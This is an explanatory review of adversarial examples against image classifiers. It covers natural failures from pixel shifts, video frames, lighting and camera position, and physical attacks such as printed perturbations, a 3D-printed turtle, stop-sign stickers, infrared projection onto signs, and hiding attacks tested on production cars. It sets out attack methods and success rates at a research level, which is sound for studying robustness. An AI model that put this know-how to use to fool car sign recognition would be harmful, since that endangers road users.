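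A one-pixel shift is nearly invisible, but it changes pixel values substantially. In a 224 by 224 photograph whose neighbouring values typically differ by 10 grey levels, the shift has an L2 size of about 15. Random patterns of about half that size changed 10% of CaffeNet's labels. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it gives no reason to think that shifts are especially harmful for their size.

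Newer models have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows one-pixel shifts that make both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, give inconsistent answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The tests shifted each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and moved the strip that fell off one edge to the other. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of 560 pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer for 17%. Neither model is current, and cameras do not wrap pictures around in this way.

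A single shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers on average. If eight shifts each had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, about 49% of pictures would have changed at least once, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of unstable pictures. A model isn't always undecided about such pictures. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed a smaller model's answer from "yes" to "no" when the question was "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" Across a range of shifts, the probability that this model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave its answer swung widely rather than staying near 50%.

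### The next video frame

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical pictures that nobody has edited. Gu and colleagues used YouTube clips of 23 kinds of object and trained 12 network designs in two ways each, giving 24 models. They took frames that a model labelled correctly and checked whether it was also right on the five frames before and after, at 15 frames a second. Models were more likely to be right on frames closer in time to the original frame.

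They also found that between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel averaged 213 grey levels. Only 1.6% of pairs stayed within 16 grey levels, a generous limit for an attack. Among pairs where the model went from right to wrong, fewer than 0.01% stayed within that limit, so perturbations of the usual size account for almost none of the failures in video. However, a single pixel at a moving edge can raise the maximum change above 200, so the L2 size would have been more informative.

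Some neighbouring frames look different, for example when the camera swings. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, therefore had four trained reviewers compare frames in pairs and discard pairs that differed visibly in motion, blur or background. The reviewers discarded about a fifth of the pairs, including those with wrong labels. This left 3,139 sets from two video collections, each with one chosen frame and typically 20 similar ones within about a third of a second. A model counted as correct on a set only if it classified every frame correctly. The table gives results for one of the collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

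| Network | Chosen frame | Worst similar frame | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet training | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained with Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 50.6% | 16.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, further trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |

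The median drop was 16 points here and 10 points on the other collection. Without the human review, the drop for the ResNet-152 in the last row would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6, so visibly different frames explain only a little of the drop.

Shankar and colleagues note that the best classifiers in Gu and colleagues' study lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Most of the gap between that figure and the 16-point drop Shankar and colleagues report comes from the scoring. Gu and colleagues counted errors across all neighbouring frames, while Shankar and colleagues counted a failure if the classifier got any of about 20 frames wrong, which amounts to a small search for an error. Neighbouring frames are no harder on average than the chosen one, so a user would see the answer go wrong on some frames in roughly one short clip in six, rather than a 16-point fall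 in overall accuracy.

Training on noise didn't help in this table, and adversarial training helped slightly but greatly reduced accuracy. The correlations in Gu and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Across their 24 models, robustness to neighbouring frames correlated strongly with robustness to small shifts (0.97) and to changes in colour saturation (0.96), but less with robustness to Gaussian noise (0.65). Shifting and recolouring test pictures is therefore a better way than adding noise to predict how well a model will classify a moving scene.

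### A different lamp or exposure

Most tests of lighting alter stored image files. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They turned the ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures from the resulting collection, ImageNet-ES.

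| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

These drops are very large, but many of the changes were substantial. Some manual settings erased the content of the picture, so no classifier could have recognized it. The automatic exposure results are more surprising, because cameras choose those settings to produce pictures that look good to people, yet most of the models did worse with them than with the average manual setting. One possible reason is that a glowing screen in a dark room causes the camera's light meter to misjudge the exposure.

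How good a photograph looked to a person did not reliably predict accuracy either. Some photographs from the settings with the highest accuracy were so pale that people would struggle to read them, and some from the settings with the lowest accuracy were easier to make out.

The test closest to someone switching on a lamp changed only the ceiling lights and left the camera on automatic. Accuracy moved by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of labels that changed may be larger, because new errors and corrected errors cancel out in an accuracy figure. With the camera fixed at a single manual setting, changing the lights moved accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

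A screen makes its own light, so ceiling lamps affect it less than they would a mug on a table. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a follow-up collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse. It has 192,000 photographs taken under six lighting arrangements, and the subjects were printed pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Flat prints still don't cast shadows on themselves as solid objects do.

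The 2025 paper also tested a remedy that leaves the classifier unchanged. The camera tries several settings and keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident. Across the two collections, this raised accuracy by up to 47.58% over the other methods tested. A large part of the failure therefore came from exposures the model handles badly and did not require a rare combination of pixel values.

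Simulated distortions were a poor substitute for these real ones in training. In the 2024 study, training a ResNet-50 on strong artificial distortions raised its accuracy on a standard set of artificially damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real photographs from the studio to otherwise plain training raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

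### Searching for a bad camera position

The video and lighting studies mostly tested whatever changes occurred. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, instead searched for failures, but only among scenes of the kind the networks had trained on. They used computer graphics so that they would know the exact range of scenes used in training. Each picture shows one object in a plain material on a constant background, from 11 categories with 40 different 3D models each. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, the point it faces, its tilt and its field of view. Each scene also has one to four lamps, with eleven numbers describing each lamp. Madan and colleagues drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges and rendered about half a million training pictures.

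The search starts from a scene that the network labels correctly. A program draws a batch of slightly different camera settings from a normal distribution centered on the original, renders a picture for each, and records the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the settings where that probability was lowest before drawing the next batch. It stops at the first wrong label or after 15 rounds. This method needs no gradient, and Madan and colleagues found that gradient searches struggled with so few numbers to adjust.

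| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Search over camera succeeds | Search over light succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For the ResNet18 without pretraining, the successful searches changed the camera position by an average of 1.83% of its range, and the light by 6.52%. The camera could be up to 8 units from the object in any direction. If the range is the full 16 units, 1.83% is about 0.3 units, which at a medium distance shifts the viewing angle by roughly 4 degrees, and most people would call that the same view.

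The 71% is the share of correctly labelled scenes for which this program found a failure nearby. It is not the chance that a random bump to the camera would cause an error. Estimating that would require testing random bumps of the same size. The failures can't be extremely rare, though, because the program found them within 15 rounds of trials. Searches over independent pixel noise are much less likely to find failures.

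The networks were also not very accurate. This ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random scenes, and Madan and colleagues found no particular camera positions where the errors clustered. When errors are spread throughout the range, a search that starts from a correctly classified scene will often find one. The less accurate networks in the table generally had higher failure rates, which fits this explanation. The rates are also imprecise, because each comes from 20 starting pictures, repeated ten times.

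Madan and colleagues have partial evidence that even a much better network might not be safe. They trained networks to separate two blocks of random points in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had an error near almost every test point, unless the training set was very large. Fixing this took almost 100 times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and 10 million points were not enough in 500. These were points and not pictures, so I would put limited weight on this result for cameras. They also ran the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates new views from a single picture, and found failures for a ResNet18 and for CLIP, but they present these as examples and give no failure rate.

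Larger camera movements are a serious problem for some robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and a written command into movements of a robot arm. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that moving the camera by 15 degrees cut the success rate of one such model, trained from a single viewpoint, to 6.3%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes lowered success rates from over 90% to below 30%. Fifteen degrees is not a slight change, and this failure differs from a wrong label because a robot that has learned to reach from one camera position will reach for the wrong place when the camera moves, even if it recognizes everything in the picture.

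### Three things called "natural adversarial examples"

Researchers use the phrase "natural adversarial example" for three different things, and only one of them says much about whether small structured distortions occur.

In one use of the term, Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, applies it to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers should be able to label but get wrong, sometimes because they rely on the background. Basart also calls them "hard-negative examples", which is a better name. The photographs have no nearly identical counterparts that the model gets right, so there is no distortion to measure. A low score on ImageNet-A shows that the model has blind spots, but because the photographs were chosen for their difficulty, it doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary ones.

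Rozsa and colleagues (2016) use the phrase for a misclassified picture that a tiny change would correct. Such a picture is near a decision boundary, but the definition doesn't cover how it got there. It may seem more relevant because one can think of the picture as a correctly classified one with an adversarial perturbation already added, but nothing in the world need have added it. The tiny correction is itself a computed change, and ordinary networks are so sensitive to computed changes that most of their mistakes would probably qualify. Szegedy and colleagues could push AlexNet to "ostrich" with an average change of 1.7 grey levels, so pushing a mislabelled picture to its correct label should be about as easy.

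The remaining use is for a label that flips between two near-identical views, as in the video frames. Only this use bears on the question, because both pictures exist and a real camera or scene produced the structured distortion between them. Such distortions clearly occur and cause errors. They look small to a person, but a moving edge or a one-pixel shift is large by any of the usual pixel measures. The best evidence for real distortions of only a few grey levels is still the repeated captures of an unchanged scene, but those pictures may simply have been very close to a decision boundary.

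## Can a computed distortion be produced in the physical world on purpose?

Yes, researchers have used printed pictures, a 3D-printed turtle, stickers on a stop sign and infrared light to fool classifiers that take their images from a camera. But distortions that keep working as the camera moves are usually far larger than those that fool a classifier when added directly to an image file. Most of them are visible to people or work only on certain cameras.

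All of these are physical attacks, in which the distortion is in the scene, the light path or the sensor and reaches the model through its own camera. An attacker who edits a file can set every pixel value exactly, but one who prints a picture has much less control because the printer's inks, the room's lamp, the lens, the sensor and the image signal processor all change the pattern before it reaches the classifier.

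### Printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether ordinary adversarial perturbations survive printing and photography. They computed perturbations for Inception v3 with a maximum change of 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, using three methods. The first, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. The second takes many steps of one grey level each. The third also takes many steps, but towards the label the network gave the lowest probability, which produces stranger mistakes, such as labelling a dog "airplane".

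The researchers printed clean and perturbed pictures on ordinary paper and photographed them with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of the sheets let a program correct the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. The network therefore received well-aligned pictures, which a moving camera would not provide.

The table shows accuracy for randomly chosen pictures. Of the pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, the last column gives the share that it still labelled wrongly after they were photographed.

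| Search and maximum change | Perturbed file | Photo of clean print | Photo of perturbed print | Errors that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 grey levels | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 87.5% |
| One step, 8 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 66.7% |
| One step, 4 | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| One step, 2 | 35.3% | 65.7% | 54.5% | 38.9% |
| Many steps, 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| Many steps, 2 | 28.4% | 70.7% | 62.6% | 28.3% |
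| Least likely label, 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 27.8% |
| Least likely label, 2 | 20.6% | 71.6% | 68.6% | 17.9% |

Each row comes from about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the search that was most effective on files was clearly the least effective on printed pictures. At 16 grey levels, aiming for the least likely label left 1% of the files correctly labelled, but accuracy rose to 60% when the pictures were printed and photographed. The one-step perturbations lost almost none of their effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step searches rely on subtler patterns that the camera destroys more easily. The one-step method also transferred better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

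The last column somewhat overstates the attacks' success, because photographing a print causes errors even without a perturbation. A second version of the experiment used only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when perturbed. For the least-likely-label search at 2 grey levels, the network labelled 93.1% of the perturbed photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% of the clean ones. Photographing the prints had completely removed the attack's effect, and the remaining errors would have occurred without it.

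For the one-step method at 2 grey levels, the figures were 49.5% and 88.9%. So a change close to the limit of what people can see can survive being printed and photographed with a phone, at least on pictures an attacker has picked because they are easy to attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also used software to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 perturbed pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the errors from the one-step and the ordinary many-step searches. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80 or 90% for the many-step searches. Blur and compression remove the fine pattern, which remains when a picture is only brightened.

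None of the three searches took the camera into account, so these results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of their prints to a phone app that used a different model, and the app's label changed from right to wrong. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

### What happens when the camera moves

In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that such perturbations were not a worry for self-driving cars, whose cameras see a sign from many distances and angles. They tested perturbed road signs on object detectors, which have to find the sign in the scene as well as identify it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) summarizes this result as showing that detectors of the time could not be attacked.

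Distance can erase a fine pattern. Suppose a perturbation brightens one pixel by 8 grey levels and darkens the next by 8. From twice as far away, both may fall on a single camera pixel, where the two changes cancel. Turning the camera slightly mixes neighbouring pixels in a similar way.

But Lu and colleagues tested perturbations that were not designed to survive movement. Their result is therefore good evidence about the standard searches but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

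### Searching over many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by including the movement in the search. An ordinary search for a chosen wrong label looks for an altered picture x′, close to the original x, that maximizes

log P(target label | x′)

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. Athalye and colleagues instead maximize an average over many views:

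average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is one way the picture might be seen, for example rotated by 10 degrees, a little darker and with some noise. The first term rewards the target label in that view. The second penalizes visible change, and λ sets how heavily. This change is measured as a distance in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The method is called expectation over transformation.

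The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a new sample of views, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to adjust the distortion. Changes that help in one view and hurt in another mostly cancel out, leaving changes that help in most views.

For a solid object, x is the coloured surface of a 3D model, and t renders the model from a particular direction under particular lighting. Each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted mixture of surface colours plus the background, so the program can calculate how changes to the surface colours would affect the classifier's output.

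Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on the classifier Inception v3, using 1,000 flat pictures, each with a random target label. The simulated views of each picture included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale and position, slight lightening or darkening, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 26 grey levels. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views.

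The test on solid objects used ten 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels for each. The simulated views could be from any side. The success rate averaged 83.4% but varied a lot between objects and targets.

They then had two objects printed in colour. The printer's colours were inaccurate and varied between prints, so they added random colour errors to the views in the search. They also varied the lighting in those views from half to double brightness. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

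| Printed object | Target label | Target label given | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give the altered prints the target label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The altered surfaces seem to contain something that the network associates with guns or coffee in general, which would help explain why they fool it from so many angles.

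This counters the claim that movement always defeats an attack. It doesn't fully address the concern of Lu and colleagues, which was about detectors and road signs, because the test used a classifier and small objects close to the camera. The test also covered only two objects, and their results differed greatly.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested a real road sign. An attacker can't alter the sign's background, which changes as a car approaches, and a camera may not register a very faint pattern. They therefore used visible changes, limited to a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti or abstract art. People are used to vandalized signs and may not find the stickers suspicious.

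Their search also averages over many views, but it uses photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, in case the simulation misses some physical effect. They minimize a quantity with three parts: the size of the sticker pattern, a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the average loss for the target label across the views. They chose where to put the stickers by first running a search that favours changing few pixels and looking at where the changes clustered.

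They trained two classifiers, one mainly on American signs (91% accuracy) and one mainly on German signs (95.7%). The targets were "speed limit 45" and "speed limit 80". In the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from fixed distances and angles. In the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign, drove past at up to 32 kilometres an hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

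| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, subtle pattern | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Errors this frequent would survive a majority vote over several frames.

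The main weakness is that Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so the test left out the step of locating the sign. With partly random crops that kept most or all of the sign, the American classifier gave the target label in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. They gave some wrong label, whether the target or another, in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. Careful cropping therefore helped the attack produce the target label, but the stickers still caused errors in most cases without it.

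They compared the stickered sign with a clean sign, not with one carrying random stickers of the same size, which would have been the equivalent of a noise control. These figures therefore don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of covering part of the sign. The consistent target label is some evidence that the search mattered, since there is no reason to expect random stickers to produce "speed limit 45" consistently.

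A single computed sticker on a microwave made Inception v3 label it "phone" in 90% of cases. A sticker on a coffee mug produced the target label "cash machine" in 71.4% of cases and some wrong label every time. These tests covered a shorter range of distances because the objects are smaller. All the classifiers in these experiments were research models, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

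### The price of surviving more views

A simple calculation shows why a perturbation tends to have to be larger for each view added. Suppose that in every view the decision boundary is flat and the nearest error is a distance r away, but in a different direction for each view. To fool the classifier in all of them, a perturbation needs a component of length r in each direction. If the directions for K views are all perpendicular, the smallest such perturbation has a length of r√K by Pythagoras, which is 10r for 100 views.

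Real views of an object overlap, so their adversarial directions are partly the same, and a pattern that works across them can be smaller than if the directions were unrelated. But printing the pattern or photographing it from a distance weakens it. If only half of its contrast remains in the camera's image, the attacker has to double the original contrast.

Both sets of measurements show this effect. In the paper prints, about half of the errors caused by a one-step perturbation of 4 grey levels remained, compared with almost nine tenths at 16 grey levels. In the simulations of Athalye and colleagues, the average change per pixel was 0.000056 for flat pictures seen from limited angles and 0.0059 for solid objects seen from any side, about 100 times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the objects differ and the searches penalized visible change to different degrees. Their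 perturbations range from invisible to noticeable.

The stickers on the stop sign are a far larger distortion still, but they avoid suspicion because of what they look like. If they covered a tenth of the picture and changed each value there by 150 grey levels, the RMS change over the whole picture would be about 47 grey levels. That is close to the 52 grey levels of random noise estimated to change most of CaffeNet's labels. The comparison is rough because the networks and pictures are different, but it suggests that a robust physical attack can lose most or all of the size advantage that adversarial perturbations have over random noise.

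An attacker can also reach the same L2 size by changing many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their prints, which change every pixel a little, with another team's attack on face recognition, which used patterned glasses frames. The wearer can alter only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as the printer allows. When an attacker can't control the background behind a real object, a strong change in a small area is often the only option.

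#### A claim of invisible physical perturbations

In 2024, researchers claimed to have made physical perturbations that people can't see, with a small limit on the maximum change. A classifier's accuracy fell to zero on photographs of their printouts. In CARLA, a driving simulator, patches with small changes reduced an object detector's average precision to 4.22%. Average precision is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. Here, a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

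The real process of printing and photographing has no formula that a gradient search can work backwards through. The method therefore applies the exact distortion when it computes the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the distortion had changed nothing. This shortcut can work as long as the distorted picture still roughly lines up with the original.

Both settings give the attacker a good deal of control, so the results contradict the trade-off less than they first appear to. On a printout, the attacker chooses every pixel of the picture, including the background. To run a search that applies the exact distortion, the attacker also has to know which distortion to prepare for. In a simulator, the experimenter knows the whole process from the painted surface to the finished picture, and the patch has no printing errors unless somebody programs them in.

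The claim is therefore believable for known conditions, and it goes well beyond the partial success of the 2-grey-level prints in 2016. It is much weaker evidence that the attack would work on a street sign, which unfamiliar cameras pass at different distances and in changing light. A convincing test would keep the maximum allowed change fixed, gradually widen the range of distances, angles and lighting, and record when the attack stops working.

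### Infrared light

A distortion can be large and still go unseen if it uses light outside the visible range. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of that range. Many cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared light, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, say that carmakers often leave the filter out, partly because it makes the camera worse in low light.

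One attack projects patterns of infrared light onto traffic signs. The pattern divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 blocks, and the attacker decides which blocks stay dark, so there are at most 256 on/off choices. Fewer matter in practice, because some blocks miss the sign. The attacker can't choose the colour, which shifts mostly towards red, and has only limited control of the strength.

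A search with 256 directions covers a tiny share of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture. By the formula for random subspaces, it should need a perturbation about 24 times as long as the smallest possible one. This is only a rough guide because on/off blocks aren't random directions, but it is consistent with the patterns being very obvious in the camera's picture.

Zimmer and colleagues chose the blocks by trial and error, using only the classifier's output probabilities. Their program changed some of the blocks at random and kept the change if the wrong answer became more likely, averaging over simulated angles, distances, brightness and motion blur. In a simulated comparison on German signs, this search succeeded about 90.6% of the time on average, and placing the blocks at random worked about half as often. So even random patterns of this strength are quite harmful, unlike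 small independent noise.

The experiments tested ten patterns for each kind of error, using real signs and cameras. The table gives the share of patterns that worked for the fixed camera, and the share of video frames in which a pattern worked for the moving car.

| Intended error | Indoors, fixed | Outdoors, fixed | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
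| Higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are strong results, and they cover many distances because the car approached from 30 metres away. Nine of ten patterns also worked with a second camera. However, the results for moving cars come from cropped frames, as in the stop-sign experiment.

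The biggest limit is daylight, because a projected pattern of fixed strength fades as other light increases. The fixed tests took place at about 1,000 lux on the sign, which is like a dull, overcast day, and full daylight is at least ten times brighter. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulation, the attack got German speed limits misread as the lowest one in 92.5% of cases at 2,000 lux, 81.4% at 3,000 and 41.1% at 4,000. A camera with an infrared filter would also block most of the pattern.

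Visible-light projectors offer more control because they can set the colour and brightness of almost every point on an object, but people can see the projection. Infrared laser light is invisible but produces only a few large spots. According to Zimmer and colleagues, earlier attacks with infrared lasers could make a classifier give a wrong label, but the attacker could not choose which one.

### Patterns for one camera

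The attacks described so far are meant to work on as many cameras as possible. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, by Phan, Mannan and Heide, instead looks for patterns that fool a classifier behind one particular camera but leave it correct behind others. These patterns are designed to exploit differences in image processing, which changed some labels even without an attacker in the comparison of phones and file formats.

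The search minimizes a sum of two kinds of loss. One is low when the classifier gives the target label to the picture from the chosen camera. The other is low when the classifier's output for the other cameras' pictures doesn't change.

The image signal processor in a real camera is closed hardware, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient through it. Phan and colleagues therefore train a neural network to imitate the processor and compute the gradient through that network. An imitation whose pictures looked right to people was not accurate enough for the attack. In one example, a perturbation computed this way was meant to make the classifier output "Shetland", but with the real processor the classifier still output "snowbird". Phan and colleagues then trained the network further on perturbed versions of the pictures under attack. The new perturbation worked with the real processor, and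 the classifier output "Shetland" with 89% confidence.

The attack succeeded in 92% of cases on a chosen processor. The processors tested included real automotive hardware, but the distortion was digital, because the attacker altered the raw sensor readings before the processor received them. At a resolution of 1,920 by 1,200, the attacker controlled about 2.3 million numbers. An attacker would need access to the inside of the camera to do this, which is at least as hard as editing the finished picture.

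The other version is closer to a physical attack. Phan and colleagues displayed altered pictures to a camera, tuned them to one lens, and succeeded 90% of the time. But the display fills the scene, and the attacker controls every pixel on it. An attacker would not have that control on an ordinary street, and a pattern that depends on small differences between lenses probably also depends on the camera's position.

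### Lens marks, sound, radio waves and fog

An attacker can also change the picture in several ways through the camera's lens or electronics. A small translucent mark on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in every picture as a soft, coloured blob. The attacker can choose each mark's position, size, colour and opacity, which takes about seven numbers. Ten marks give 70 numbers, and by the same rough formula, the smallest perturbation limited to 70 directions is about 46 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The marks also have to work for whatever the camera is pointed at next, as a universal pattern does.

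Zimmer and colleagues list ultrasonic signals and electromagnetic interference among the known ways to attack a camera, but give no success rates. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensors that some cameras use to steady the picture. The camera then corrects for a movement that isn't happening, which blurs the picture. The attacker controls little more than the direction and strength of the blur. Blur can cause errors, as it did with the wrist radiographs, but causing a chosen wrong label should be much harder with so little control.

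Radio waves can disturb the electrical signals that carry a camera sensor's readings. A camera usually reads its sensor row by row, so the disturbance tends to produce stripes or bands. The attacker can vary the strength and timing of the radio waves. If the timing matches the camera's readout, this gives more control over the distortion than a simple blur does. Otherwise, the stripes drift from frame to frame, and the attacker is close to picking distortions at random.

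With simulated fog, the number of controls depends on how honestly the program imitates fog. In the standard formula, each pixel becomes

t × original value + (1 − t) × fog brightness

where t is the share of light that gets through, which falls with distance. Even fog has only two numbers to adjust, its density and its brightness, and a search over them is really a search for bad weather. Some natural fog is patchy, so a program can reasonably allow a few more. But if it lets the density vary freely from pixel to pixel, the attacker has tens of thousands of controls, and the result is an ordinary adversarial perturbation with a whitish tint. Nobody can arrange real droplets that precisely, so success with such a pattern would reveal little about driving in fog.

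## Do physical distortions work against systems in use?

Some physical distortions work against systems in use, but far less often than results on research models suggest. In the first large-scale test on production cars, 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked. A product may resist a distortion because its model differs from the one the attacker used, or because it combines many frames or several sensors. Some of these features can help other kinds of attack succeed.

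### Altered signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using computed signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, to find out how general such results are.

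Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a real sign. They chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred to other models in physical tests. RP2 comes from the team behind the stop-sign stickers. The cars' software is closed, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

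They drove each car past the signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Keeps detected signs in memory | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
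| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Transfer between research models was a poor guide to which attack would work on a product. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but was one of the two methods that fooled C2.

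Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one car model from each of four brands.

### What a memory of signs changes

Wang and colleagues discovered the memory by showing each car a sign for one or three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it disappears.

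With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because one detection is enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign that isn't real, only has to work once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. If the stretches are independent, the success rates are

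hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a probability of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed attacks. They measured the attacks outdoors, on the research models for which they had computed the patterns. The table shows the results for hiding a stop sign.

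| Method | Average success per frame | Success at the worst distance | Calculated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

For SIB's appearing attack, the calculated rate was 87.6%, although its average success per frame was only about a third of the hiding attack's.

The calculation probably exaggerates the difference. A patch that hides a sign in one stretch is more likely to hide it in the next, because the patch, the light and the detector are the same. So the true success rate for hiding can be higher than the product, and the rate for appearing can be lower than its formula gives.

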